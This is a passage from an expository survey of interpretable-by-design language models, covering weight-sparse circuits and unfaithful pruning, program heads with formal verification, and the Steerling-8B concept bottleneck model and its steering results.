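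To carry an edit across, the researchers choose a channel c in the sparse circuit and compare its activation on the actual prompt, a, with its activation on a contrasting prompt, a*. They then change the dense model's activations h to

h′ = h + s(a* − a)g

where g is the direction that the decoder assigns to channel c, after a correction for the two models' different scales, and s is a strength between 0 and 1.

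The researchers tried this on a four-layer dense model, using a sparse model of the same depth. In the first test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the edit moved the quote-type channel towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second test, the prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, and the edit used a channel that marks lines ending in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

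Both edits changed the dense model's behavior as intended, so the bridges had identified directions that influence it. But these are two hand-picked examples in a tiny model. They also don't show that the dense model normally computes its answer the way the sparse model does, since an edit can work through a pathway that is usually inactive. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than covering everything a frontier model does.

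### Circuits that pruning can invent

A pruned circuit might be small, readable and accurate without being the mechanism that the full model uses. Drori (2026) tested this in the LessWrong forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* by repeating the OpenAI work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The three sparse models had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, and the dense model had 1.4 million.

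The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsense version of the pronoun task, for which no circuit should exist. A sentence about a man had to continue with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when", as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a larger circuit is some evidence of a spurious result, but an auditor would not normally have a nonsense task for comparison. The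 model does represent the gender of names, so part of the circuit may be genuine, but pruning almost certainly created the link from gender to these two words.

Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the models they came from. In the original model, an attention head in the pronoun task attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. An auditor reading this circuit would miss how the original model finds the name.

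Some nodes behaved differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In one circuit, a node encoded the gender of the first name at the end of the prompt, but in the full model its activation there did not depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. A third had negative activations on female names in the circuit and positive activations on male names in the full model. Labels based on how these nodes behave in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

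The most worrying result for an auditor concerns new inputs. In the simplified Mary-and-John task, a typical prompt is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the answer is "him", for Leo. Drori pruned on prompts where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to that of the second. Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish these rules, because if both people are men, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

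The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the time on same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting values and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these gave the right answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the wrong rule. Runs that differed only in their starting values could produce circuits that behaved in opposite ways.

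One possible cause is the rescaling step before the logits. Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 1 towards the right answer, and the final vector has length 100. After rescaling to length 1, their combined contribution is 0.1. If pruning keeps only one of the ten but shrinks the final vector to length 5, that node alone contributes 0.2, so a tenth of the mechanism looks more than sufficient. When Drori held the rescaling factors at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These larger circuits generalised better in one model and worse in another, so rescaling is not the whole explanation.

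### Whether the fault is in the pruning

Drori blames the pruning algorithm for the unfaithful circuits and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. The algorithm rewards a circuit for being small and accurate, and some unfaithful circuits are both. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. He later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful circuits. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. One commenter replied that setting nodes to zero had generally given larger circuits in their own experiments, so which method gives smaller circuits may depend on the model.

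In a second reply, someone working on parameter decomposition described similar problems in that field and attributed them to deletions whose effects happen to cancel out. They proposed choosing the deletions at random or with an adversarial search, as VPD does. This would probably expose problems in many of Drori's circuits, but nobody in the thread reports testing it on weight-sparse models.

Drori's findings weaken the argument that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look more faithful to the model than it is, since a similar kind of deletion did so for many of these circuits. The findings cast less doubt on the circuits that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI examined by hand. They checked their descriptions with activation patching, and their account of the bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model. An auditor should ask for such a prediction before trusting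 any pruned circuit.

In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, Sheng and Fu also removed the nodes that belonged to the circuits for combined proof steps but not to the circuits for the single steps. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single steps stayed above 99%. The wide range suggests that the model had other ways to solve some of the combined tasks.

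### Describing single weights

Researchers can study a sparse model without choosing a task or pruning anything. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined when each weight matters across the full range of a model's training text. They removed one weight at a time, so no algorithm could select a misleading set of deletions.

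For each weight, they find the tokens where its removal changes the model's predictions most. A language model reads the surrounding text and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the places where the weight matters. The researchers score a function by removing the weight everywhere except in those places:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L_∅ − L₀)

L₀ is the intact model's loss, L_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight kept only where the function applies. The inverse is recovery calculated with the weight kept only where the function does not apply. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, and its score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse.

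For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3040. Restoring it in the predicted places lowers the loss to 2.3004, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers it to 2.3038. Recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.05 and the score is 0.9. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes descriptions that score well by applying to nearly every token.

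The researchers tested a sample of nonzero MLP weights from OpenAI's sparse coding model, two of Drori's models, and the dense model Pythia-70m. The strictest test required a description to score reliably well across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on one new sample | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
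| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one new sample. The stricter tests give lower figures but separate the two kinds of model more clearly. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test.

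Some descriptions were very precise. One weight in OpenAI's model mattered almost exactly when the current token was "import" or "from". A neuron that seemed simply to detect numbers had nine input weights, several of which mattered for numbers of a particular length. Another weight stopped the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. Its best description scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token and +0.83 when it could also use the previous eight.

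The last example suggests that some failures come from the descriptions rather than the weights. The functions cannot easily express meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, or keep track of something across a long passage. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. However, removing a single weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which makes any description harder to confirm and may exaggerate the advantage of sparse models.

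Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. But a list of these descriptions could still help an auditor find a connection that nobody had thought to look for, which pruning for a chosen task cannot do. The list would probably still miss weights that have backups or that matter only after a rare trigger.

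## Replacing attention heads with short programs

Even in a weight-sparse model, an auditor has to work out what the remaining connections compute. Some researchers instead write part of the computation as a program and insert it into the network. An auditor can then read the program, and software can prove properties of it. But the rest of the network may produce the same behaviour without using the program.

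### How a program head works

If xⱼ is the vector at position j, an attention head's output at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the learned matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies. A program head computes A from a readable rule about which tokens appear where, instead of from queries and keys, and keeps the learned matrices. Unlike a search for a symbolic variable in a trained network, this changes the model.

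For example, a program head's rule might be "attend to the latest token that opens a string". In `print("hello`, the head then puts all its attention on `("` and copies W_O W_V x from that position. An auditor can tell from the rule where the head attends, but not what the copied vector contains, because that depends on the learned matrices W_O and W_V and on earlier layers.

### From compiled programs to Python substitutes

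The idea grew out of RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformer weights. Researchers can use the resulting networks to test interpretability methods because they already know the algorithm each network runs.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, took the opposite approach and trained transformers under constraints that make it possible to convert the finished network into an equivalent Python program. Each variable has its own section of the residual stream, and each head matches one variable against another with a yes-or-no rule. The programs were more than 99% accurate on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting a list. On longer inputs and larger vocabularies, they lost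 accuracy faster than standard transformers, and in the hardest setting they were more than 50 percentage points behind.

Readable code can still contain faults that ordinary tests miss. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies a program of this kind that counts how often each symbol appears in a list of up to seven. The program scored 100% on a sampled test set, but an automatic checker found that it answered 6 when the list was seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but 7 was not among its possible answers because no training example had needed it. A second model of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. After retraining with more examples of high counts, five models answered every input correctly.

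It worked partly because the task was tiny. Programs that rank symbols by frequency were more than 2,000 lines long, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but not the whole algorithm. In one error, the program correctly counted four 4s, but its learned weights for that count lowered the right answer's score by 8.6 and a wrong answer's by only 1.4.

These methods all require a specially built model. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, wrote programs for heads in existing models, including GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. They recorded each head's attention on simple stories and showed a summary to a language model, which wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the text alone. They scored each function by its overlap with the real pattern,

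overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where Â is the predicted attention. If a head gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2 of its attention and the program gives them 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. The full set of 1,664 programs cost about $150 to generate. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, a program written for some other head fitted better than the head's own.

The researchers then replaced attention heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best-fitting ones. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Programs from the wrong category did enormous damage, but deleting the heads often did little damage. On question-answering tests, deletion worked about as well as the programs until roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were removed. Many of these heads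 attend mainly to the first token and contribute little.

If the model barely needs a head, successfully replacing it with a program is therefore weak evidence that the program describes what the head does. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures the role of up to 30–40% of heads. This claim is too strong for the heads they could have deleted. However, the programs beat deletion on perplexity at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

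### Four properties to prove

An average score can hide exceptions. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, sets a stricter standard, under which a circuit must give the right answer on every prompt in a declared list. In the main task, the model has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, and only the logits of those two tokens count. Write C for the circuit with everything outside it set to zero, and d(C, x) for whichever token has the higher logit on prompt x. Somani checks four properties:

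1. Equivalence: on every prompt x in the list, d(C, x) matches the answer of a short reference program.
2. Invariance: prompts that differ only in content that should not matter get the same decision.
3. Edge necessity: for each connection in the circuit, there is at least one prompt on which deleting that connection changes the decision.
4. Robustness: the decision stays the same if every coordinate of the final residual vector changes by up to 0.01.

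A solver is software that either proves such a statement or returns an input that breaks it. As Somani acknowledges, running the circuit on every prompt is enough to check the decisions themselves. Robustness needs a proof, because it covers infinitely many vectors. Suppose the right token leads by m, and u and u′ are the vectors that the unembedding matrix uses to score the two tokens. If the model has no rescaling step before the logits, the decision is safe as long as no coordinate changes by as much as

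ρ = m / Σ|uₖ − u′ₖ|.

If m is 0.6 and the sum is 40, changing every coordinate by 0.01 can reduce the lead by at most 0.4. The safe radius ρ is 0.6/40 = 0.015.

### Making the model easier to check

Somani first proved all four properties for circuits in a network of about 8,000 parameters, with 128 possible prompts per task. A model the size of GPT-2 small needed more preparation, so Somani trained one with a simpler activation function and sparsemax, an attention function that gives many tokens exactly zero weight.

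The rescaling steps, or normalisation, were still awkward for a solver because each divides a vector by its own standard deviation, which involves square roots and divisions. Over 5,000 further training steps, Somani replaced all 25 of them in turn with fixed scaling, then merged the scaling into neighbouring weights. This raised the loss by only 0.0087, to 3.206. An ordinary GPT-2 trained for comparison had a loss of 3.134, so the changes together added about 0.07 to the loss.

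An earlier attempt used a specially designed normalisation step, which reduced performance more than removing normalisation did. In one small retrained model, the solver could not determine robustness for half the prompts, although no actual failures were found. Removing normalisation eliminated this source of uncertainty.

Attention was the last obstacle, because multiplying queries by keys gives products of unknowns. With a program head, the prompt alone determines the attention pattern, and the rest of the head's computation is linear.

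### Retraining around the program

A program rarely matches the head it replaces exactly, so the obvious next step is to retrain the model until it works properly again. Even in the 8,000-parameter network, this repeatedly defeated the purpose:

1. Ordinary retraining restored the right answers, but the model could produce them without the program.
2. Somani changed the training objective to make each program head important on its own. The computation moved to another head further downstream.
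3. Somani then trained against removing the heads both separately and together, in the full model and in the circuit, and replaced the new head with a program too. This worked.

The final recipe failed on the larger model. Somani's search for a quote-closing circuit in that model had selected two heads, 7.11 and 9.0, numbered by layer and position. Two attempts of 10,000 steps each did not reach exact agreement. After Somani fixed a bug and extended the training, the model got every answer right with an acceptable perplexity, but removing both programs together changed none of its decisions. The extra training pressure had reduced the right answer's lead, but never enough to make the answer wrong.

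An auditor who read the installed rules at this point would have had an accurate description of two heads the model did not need. Checking the model's answers would not have revealed the problem, because they were all correct.

### A second route that was already there

To check whether retraining had created a second route to the answer, Somani tested the model from before any program was inserted. Setting heads 7.11 and 9.0 to zero still left 1,256 of 1,280 decisions (98.1%) correct, so the model already had a second route. Removing the whole selected circuit left only 710 correct, not far above the 640 that a model would get by always choosing the same quotation mark. The second route therefore probably shares the circuit's early parts, which detect the type of mark, and uses other heads to carry that information forward.

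Before retraining, the programs made almost no difference. With both installed, the model made 23 mistakes, all among the 24 prompts that the second route got wrong, so the programs corrected only one answer compared with deleting the two heads. Retraining then had only 23 mistakes left to fix and could fix them by changing any part of the network. On the other 1,256 prompts, a right answer is no evidence that the model used the programs, because the second route also gets those prompts right.

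Redundancy like this is probably common. In the Mary-and-John task, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the backup heads their method had selected at their original outputs. The right name's lead then fell sharply, confirming that these backups compensate for the main heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports structurally different circuits with the same function in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

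Somani measured how well the second route works but did not identify the heads in it. Gong and colleagues' method could help find them, because it ranks heads by how much more they matter once the main ones are removed. But when Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method scored only 0.40 at finding the known backups, below the chance level of 0.5. An auditor who starts by removing the wrong heads will therefore probably miss the second route.

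### Freezing the other weights

Somani's solution was to train only weights that have no effect once the program heads are removed, instead of retraining the whole model. Somani kept every weight outside the program heads fixed and recorded a hash (a digital fingerprint) of those weights before and after training to show that none had changed.

Training cannot create a new bypass, because with the program heads removed, the output depends only on the frozen weights. Those weights don't change, so the model without its program heads must give exactly the same outputs after training as before. This doesn't rule out the old bypass, which is part of the frozen weights. With both heads removed, the model still made 1,256 correct decisions.

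Adjusting only two numbers, the output strengths of the two heads, corrected all 23 mistakes. The final version trained the heads' W_V and W_O matrices instead, because this gave the best perplexity, 25.57. That is about 3.6% higher than the 24.67 measured before the programs were inserted.

Removing head 9.0 changed no decision, so it would have failed the test Somani had announced in advance, which required each program head to be necessary on its own. Somani dropped this requirement, arguing soundly that training should not create a dependence the original model never had.

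### What the three-edge circuit proves

A new search over all 1,280 prompts left head 9.0 out and returned a circuit with three connections:

embedding → first MLP layer → program head 7.11 → logits

The circuit's layout resembles that of the quote circuit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Somani verified all four properties in about 67 seconds. The circuit gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts, and the smallest safe radius was 0.0151, above the required 0.01.

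The necessity result is weaker than it sounds, because any working circuit whose connections form a single chain would pass the test. Cutting any of the three connections disconnects the input from the output, so the circuit gives the same answer to every prompt and is wrong on the 640 that need the other mark. The result doesn't carry over to the full model, where the second route takes over. An auditor who deleted the program head to stop the model from closing quotes would find that it still closed nearly all of them correctly.

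The proof also leaves much of the circuit unexplained. It guarantees the circuit's decisions but doesn't describe how the first MLP layer represents the quotation mark or what the head's learned matrices do with that representation.

The guarantee also covers only the declared list of prompts. Somani used all 1,280 to build the circuit and held none out for testing. The solver found a counterexample outside the list, on an artificial input at most three tokens long, which Somani reports as showing the limit of the claim. The counterexample does not contradict the proof, but it shows that the circuit has not learned a rule that holds for every input.

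In a separate experiment, Somani tried to explain an existing circuit without changing it. Somani trained a small network to imitate a quote-tracking circuit from the weight-sparse work, then searched for a short program that described it. The program matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found an input in the declared domain, `! " !`, for which the circuit and its imitation produced a single quotation mark and the program produced a double one. The proposed explanation was therefore wrong. A program for a bracket-counting circuit passed the same kind of check.

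### The bracket task that needed every head

Before building the three-edge circuit, Somani tried to find exact circuits in the normalisation-free model for closing quotes and for choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. Both tasks require the model to find the opening character and copy its type. In each round, Somani selected circuits on one set of prompts, tested them once on new prompts, and then added those prompts to the selection set for the next round.

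| Prompts used for selection | New test prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The last bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it had 340 connections and 158 nodes, including all 144 attention heads. The model's heads, 12 MLP layers, embedding and output also total 158, so the circuit seems to include every part of the model and leave out only some of the connections between them. It isolates nothing that an auditor could remove. The quote circuit from the same round had 17 connections and made one mistake.

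The bracket circuit should be compared with the 17-connection quote circuit, because Somani found both by searching, whereas he built the three-edge quote circuit. The bracket and quote circuits he found still differ greatly, even though the two tasks need the same algorithm. Somani attributes this to how the model happens to distribute the two behaviours. An auditor therefore can't assume that a simple behaviour will be easy to isolate. Somani has not yet installed a bracket program in the larger model, so building a small circuit might still work where searching for one failed.

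### Proving and explaining

Somani's proof concerns a circuit in a rebuilt model. Somani does not claim that the original heads followed the installed rule or that the unmodified model contained a three-edge circuit. The proof could be useful to a developer who is willing to deploy the rebuilt model and wants a guarantee about one narrow function. Someone auditing the original model would learn only that such a mechanism is possible, and the original could close quotes quite differently.

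In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) try to explain the original model, a small, ordinarily trained transformer, by rewriting it as a program in a variant of RASP. The program has a separate variable for every path through the network. It is faithful to the network if the normalisation steps are close enough to linear, but it can be very long. They then remove every line that the output does not depend on and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count the characters and output the one with the highest count.

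Huang and colleagues accept a program even if it fails to match the network's predictions on up to 10% of inputs. The method also succeeded only on tasks where the model could handle inputs longer than those in training. Among these, it worked on the algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 formal languages. The researchers suggest that models that cannot handle longer inputs have no short program to find, which is plausible, though those models are the ones that most need an audit.

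Researchers can write exact proofs about trained networks if they design the networks to allow it. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, trained small networks to recognise relations in family trees and graphs. Their software tracks the range of values that each network can produce, extracts a logical formula, and compares it with the intended rule. In one network, the final score was about −8.4 for anyone without a father in the data and about 15.4 for anyone with one, so the sign of the score shows whether a person has a father in the data. A network that passes this check is correct on every family tree or graph in the declared domain, however large.

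Training produced a provably correct network in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on auxiliary ones. For the "maternal great-uncle" relation, four of ten networks made no mistakes in testing, but only two were proved correct. The method needs a complete statement of the right answer, which auditors of language models seldom have. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses existing verification software to check programs in another variant of RASP, but it learns those programs from examples rather than extracting them from a network's weights.

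A language model can also write a network's weights itself. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) told a coding agent to build small transformers by setting their weights in code, without training. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, the networks scored 100% on 2,000 unseen examples for each of 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting. The networks generally implemented textbook algorithms, and the smallest ones with perfect scores had a median of 166 parameters.

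To test whether these networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had a language model describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild it from only the description and the task. The rebuilt networks also scored 100% on the algorithmic tasks. The agent did worse on natural language tasks, for which nobody has an exact algorithm to write down. Its best sentiment classifier relied on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for negation, and its networks for detecting paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer.

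## Passing every prediction through named concepts

People can't write programs for most of what a language model does, but they can often name the ideas involved, such as tenancy law or a sarcastic tone. A concept bottleneck model predicts from a layer of named concepts like these. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifiers. A bird classifier, for example, might first estimate wing colour and beak shape, then choose the species from those estimates alone. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that value and see whether the predicted species changes. Training such a model requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers.

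No fixed list of concepts covers everything a model needs to write text, so later versions for generative models added concepts that the model learns without labels. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that uses this arrangement. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

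### A sum at the last layer

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the module that Guide Labs placed between the last of its 32 layers and the unembedding matrix. The module takes the final vector at each position, h, and rebuilds it as

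h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

The first sum covers 33,732 known concepts, which had labels before training began. The second covers 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. Kᵢ and Uⱼ are the concepts' directions, and kᵢ and uⱼ are their activations, between 0 and 1. The last term, ε, is the remainder that the concepts fail to reconstruct. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each position. The module resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it was trained together with the model and part of its dictionary has labels.

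The unembedding matrix is linear, so each known concept adds exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) to the logit of token y, where W_y is the vector that scores that token. Suppose two known concepts add 2.1 and 0.9 to a logit, a discovered concept adds 0.8, and the remainder adds 0.4. The logit is then 4.2, and deleting the first concept lowers it to 2.1.

This exactness is easy to achieve because the remainder makes up any shortfall. h̄ always equals h, so the unedited model would give the same logits without the module. Deleting the concept in the example changes the total only if the remainder stays at 0.4. If the module recalculated the remainder, it would rise to 2.5 and restore the total to 4.2. Any model's final vector could be split in the same way, even along random directions, given a large enough remainder. The design's value to an auditor therefore depends on how small the remainder is, whether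 the labels are right, and what happens when someone edits a concept.

### Labelling the concepts

Guide Labs created its own list of concepts because the existing ones were unsuitable. One had 40,000 entries, for example, but they were single words, which cannot capture broader or more specialised ideas. Guide Labs built its list and applied it in four steps:

1. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model tagged each chunk with words or phrases for its subject, purpose and tone.
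2. It grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones.
3. A language model named the remaining clusters, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left over 33,000 concepts.
4. A smaller model, trained on these results, labelled the 11 billion chunks of the full training text. Its 33,732 labels include about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment.

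Because a language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, Madsen and colleagues asked nine people to name 100 concepts from lists of words that were unusually common in the matching text. In 55% of responses the person recognised a clear concept, and in 17% they found the list incoherent. In a second test, people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for the names of similar concepts.

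The names are mostly sensible, but the labels on individual chunks are less reliable. A language model rated how well the assigned concepts fitted new chunks, and the average rating was 2.94, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". Steerling-8B learned its known concepts from these labels.

### Tying the labels to the model

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The first is the usual prediction loss. The second, the concept loss, compares the known concepts' activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model first combines the activations at the chunk's masked positions:

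k_chunk = 1 − Π(1 − k_t).

If a concept's activations at three positions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined value is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One strong activation is enough to make the combined value high, and the model has to learn which words express the concept. The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reconstruct the part of h that the labelled ones don't capture. The fourth penalises linear correlation between the labelled and discovered parts, so that they don't duplicate each other.

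Training also drops out the remainder at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model cannot always rely on it and has to make reasonable predictions from the concepts alone.

The model learned to detect the known concepts fairly well. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a score of 96.2% on new text, which is the chance that an example with a concept ranks above one without it. But most concepts are rare. The labelling model assigned about eight per chunk, so an average concept appears in roughly one chunk in 4,000. At 96.2%, about 150 of the other chunks would rank above the one labelled with the concept on average, though some may contain the concept without having the label.

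### How much the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the remainder's importance by adding up the absolute contributions of the known part, the discovered part and the remainder to a token's logit, then calculating the share that comes from the first two. In the example above, this share is 3.8/4.2, or 90%. For Steerling-8B, it averaged 85% after the main training run, 88% after a shorter second run and 89% after instruction tuning.

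Most of a typical logit therefore comes from the concepts, but the figure combines named concepts with discovered ones. In the example, the figure would be the same if the named concepts contributed 0.3 and the discovered ones 3.5. A small remainder can also change which token ranks higher when two logits are close. If a rival token has a logit of 4.0, all of it from concepts, removing the remainder lowers the original token's logit from 4.2 to 3.8 and puts the rival ahead.

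Guide Labs reported that removing the remainder from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, but that training a model without one reduced performance more. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described an earlier version with no remainder, so that every part of a prediction came from a concept. The company later compared the two versions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, the model scored about 36% with a remainder and about 31% without one. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance without the remainder, and Guide Labs kept it for this reason.

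### Steering and its side effects

The simplest edit changes a concept's activation in the final sum, and its effect on the logits can be predicted exactly. Madsen and colleagues instead promote a concept by adding its direction to the hidden state at several layers, starting well before the module. This edit passes through computations that nobody has explained, so its effect can't be predicted from the final sum.

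Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested steering with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A language model scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well written it was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371, which is 84% of its original value.

Madsen and colleagues later ran a similar test on 72 concepts and compared the results with those from putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and the combined score is their harmonic mean.

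| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, concept described in prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After second run, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. In the model from the main run, about a third of concepts did not become active at any steering strength, a problem the researchers associate with rarer concepts. They concluded that the model had never encountered this kind of edit and could not respond to it. The second run therefore included four short phases of training on steering. In a matched comparison, these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and barely changed benchmark results.

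Suppressing a concept also had side effects. A concept's direction raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it makes the lowered tokens more likely. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract the concept's contribution only from tokens whose logits it raises. This produces better text, but the edit no longer simply removes one term from the sum.

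*Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that editing concepts reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful response from 80% to 29%. Fine-tuning a different model, a Llama model of similar size, on 10,000 corrective examples produced a smaller reduction. One of the edits copied the concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed them on the model's response to a harmful prompt. Such an edit can block a harmful response without identifying what caused it. Guide Labs acknowledges that it focused on safety rather than broader capabilities, so the result does not show how often the same edits would spoil answers to harmless requests.

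### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues trained models of 10 million to 5 billion parameters with and without the concept module, in both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right versions. They conclude that the module worsens performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. With more training compute, concepts carried a larger share of the predictions, and their labels more closely matched the tokens that the concepts made more likely.

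The penalty showed no sign of growing in the small models, which is encouraging, but the fits are too uncertain to establish that it is fixed. Taken literally, they imply that very large left-to-right models would do better with the module, since the fitted loss approaches 1.19 with it and 1.86 without it. The researchers suspect a distortion at the small end, where the module makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model and wastes much of its capacity. It makes up only 4% of Steerling-8B. The most direct test would be to compare Steerling-8B with an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way without the module, but Madsen and colleagues report no such model.

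They compare Steerling-8B instead with other open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These are average percentages on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions tuned to follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
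| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 11% below the other models' average, which roughly supports the researchers' claim of being within 10%. The instruction-tuned version is about 26% below. Some of the gap must come from the smaller training budget and from mistakes unrelated to concepts. For example, knowledge scores fell during the main run because the training schedule masked too much of the text, and they recovered in the second run. The comparison shows that a concept-based model can be usable at this size, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the concepts cause.

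### Before the last layer

The sum at the last layer shows which concepts raised a logit, but not what activated those concepts. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application, and the largest contribution to "reject" comes from a concept for credit risk. The applicant's income or postcode might have activated that concept. The sum doesn't show which, because 32 ordinary transformer layers compute the activation before the sum is taken.

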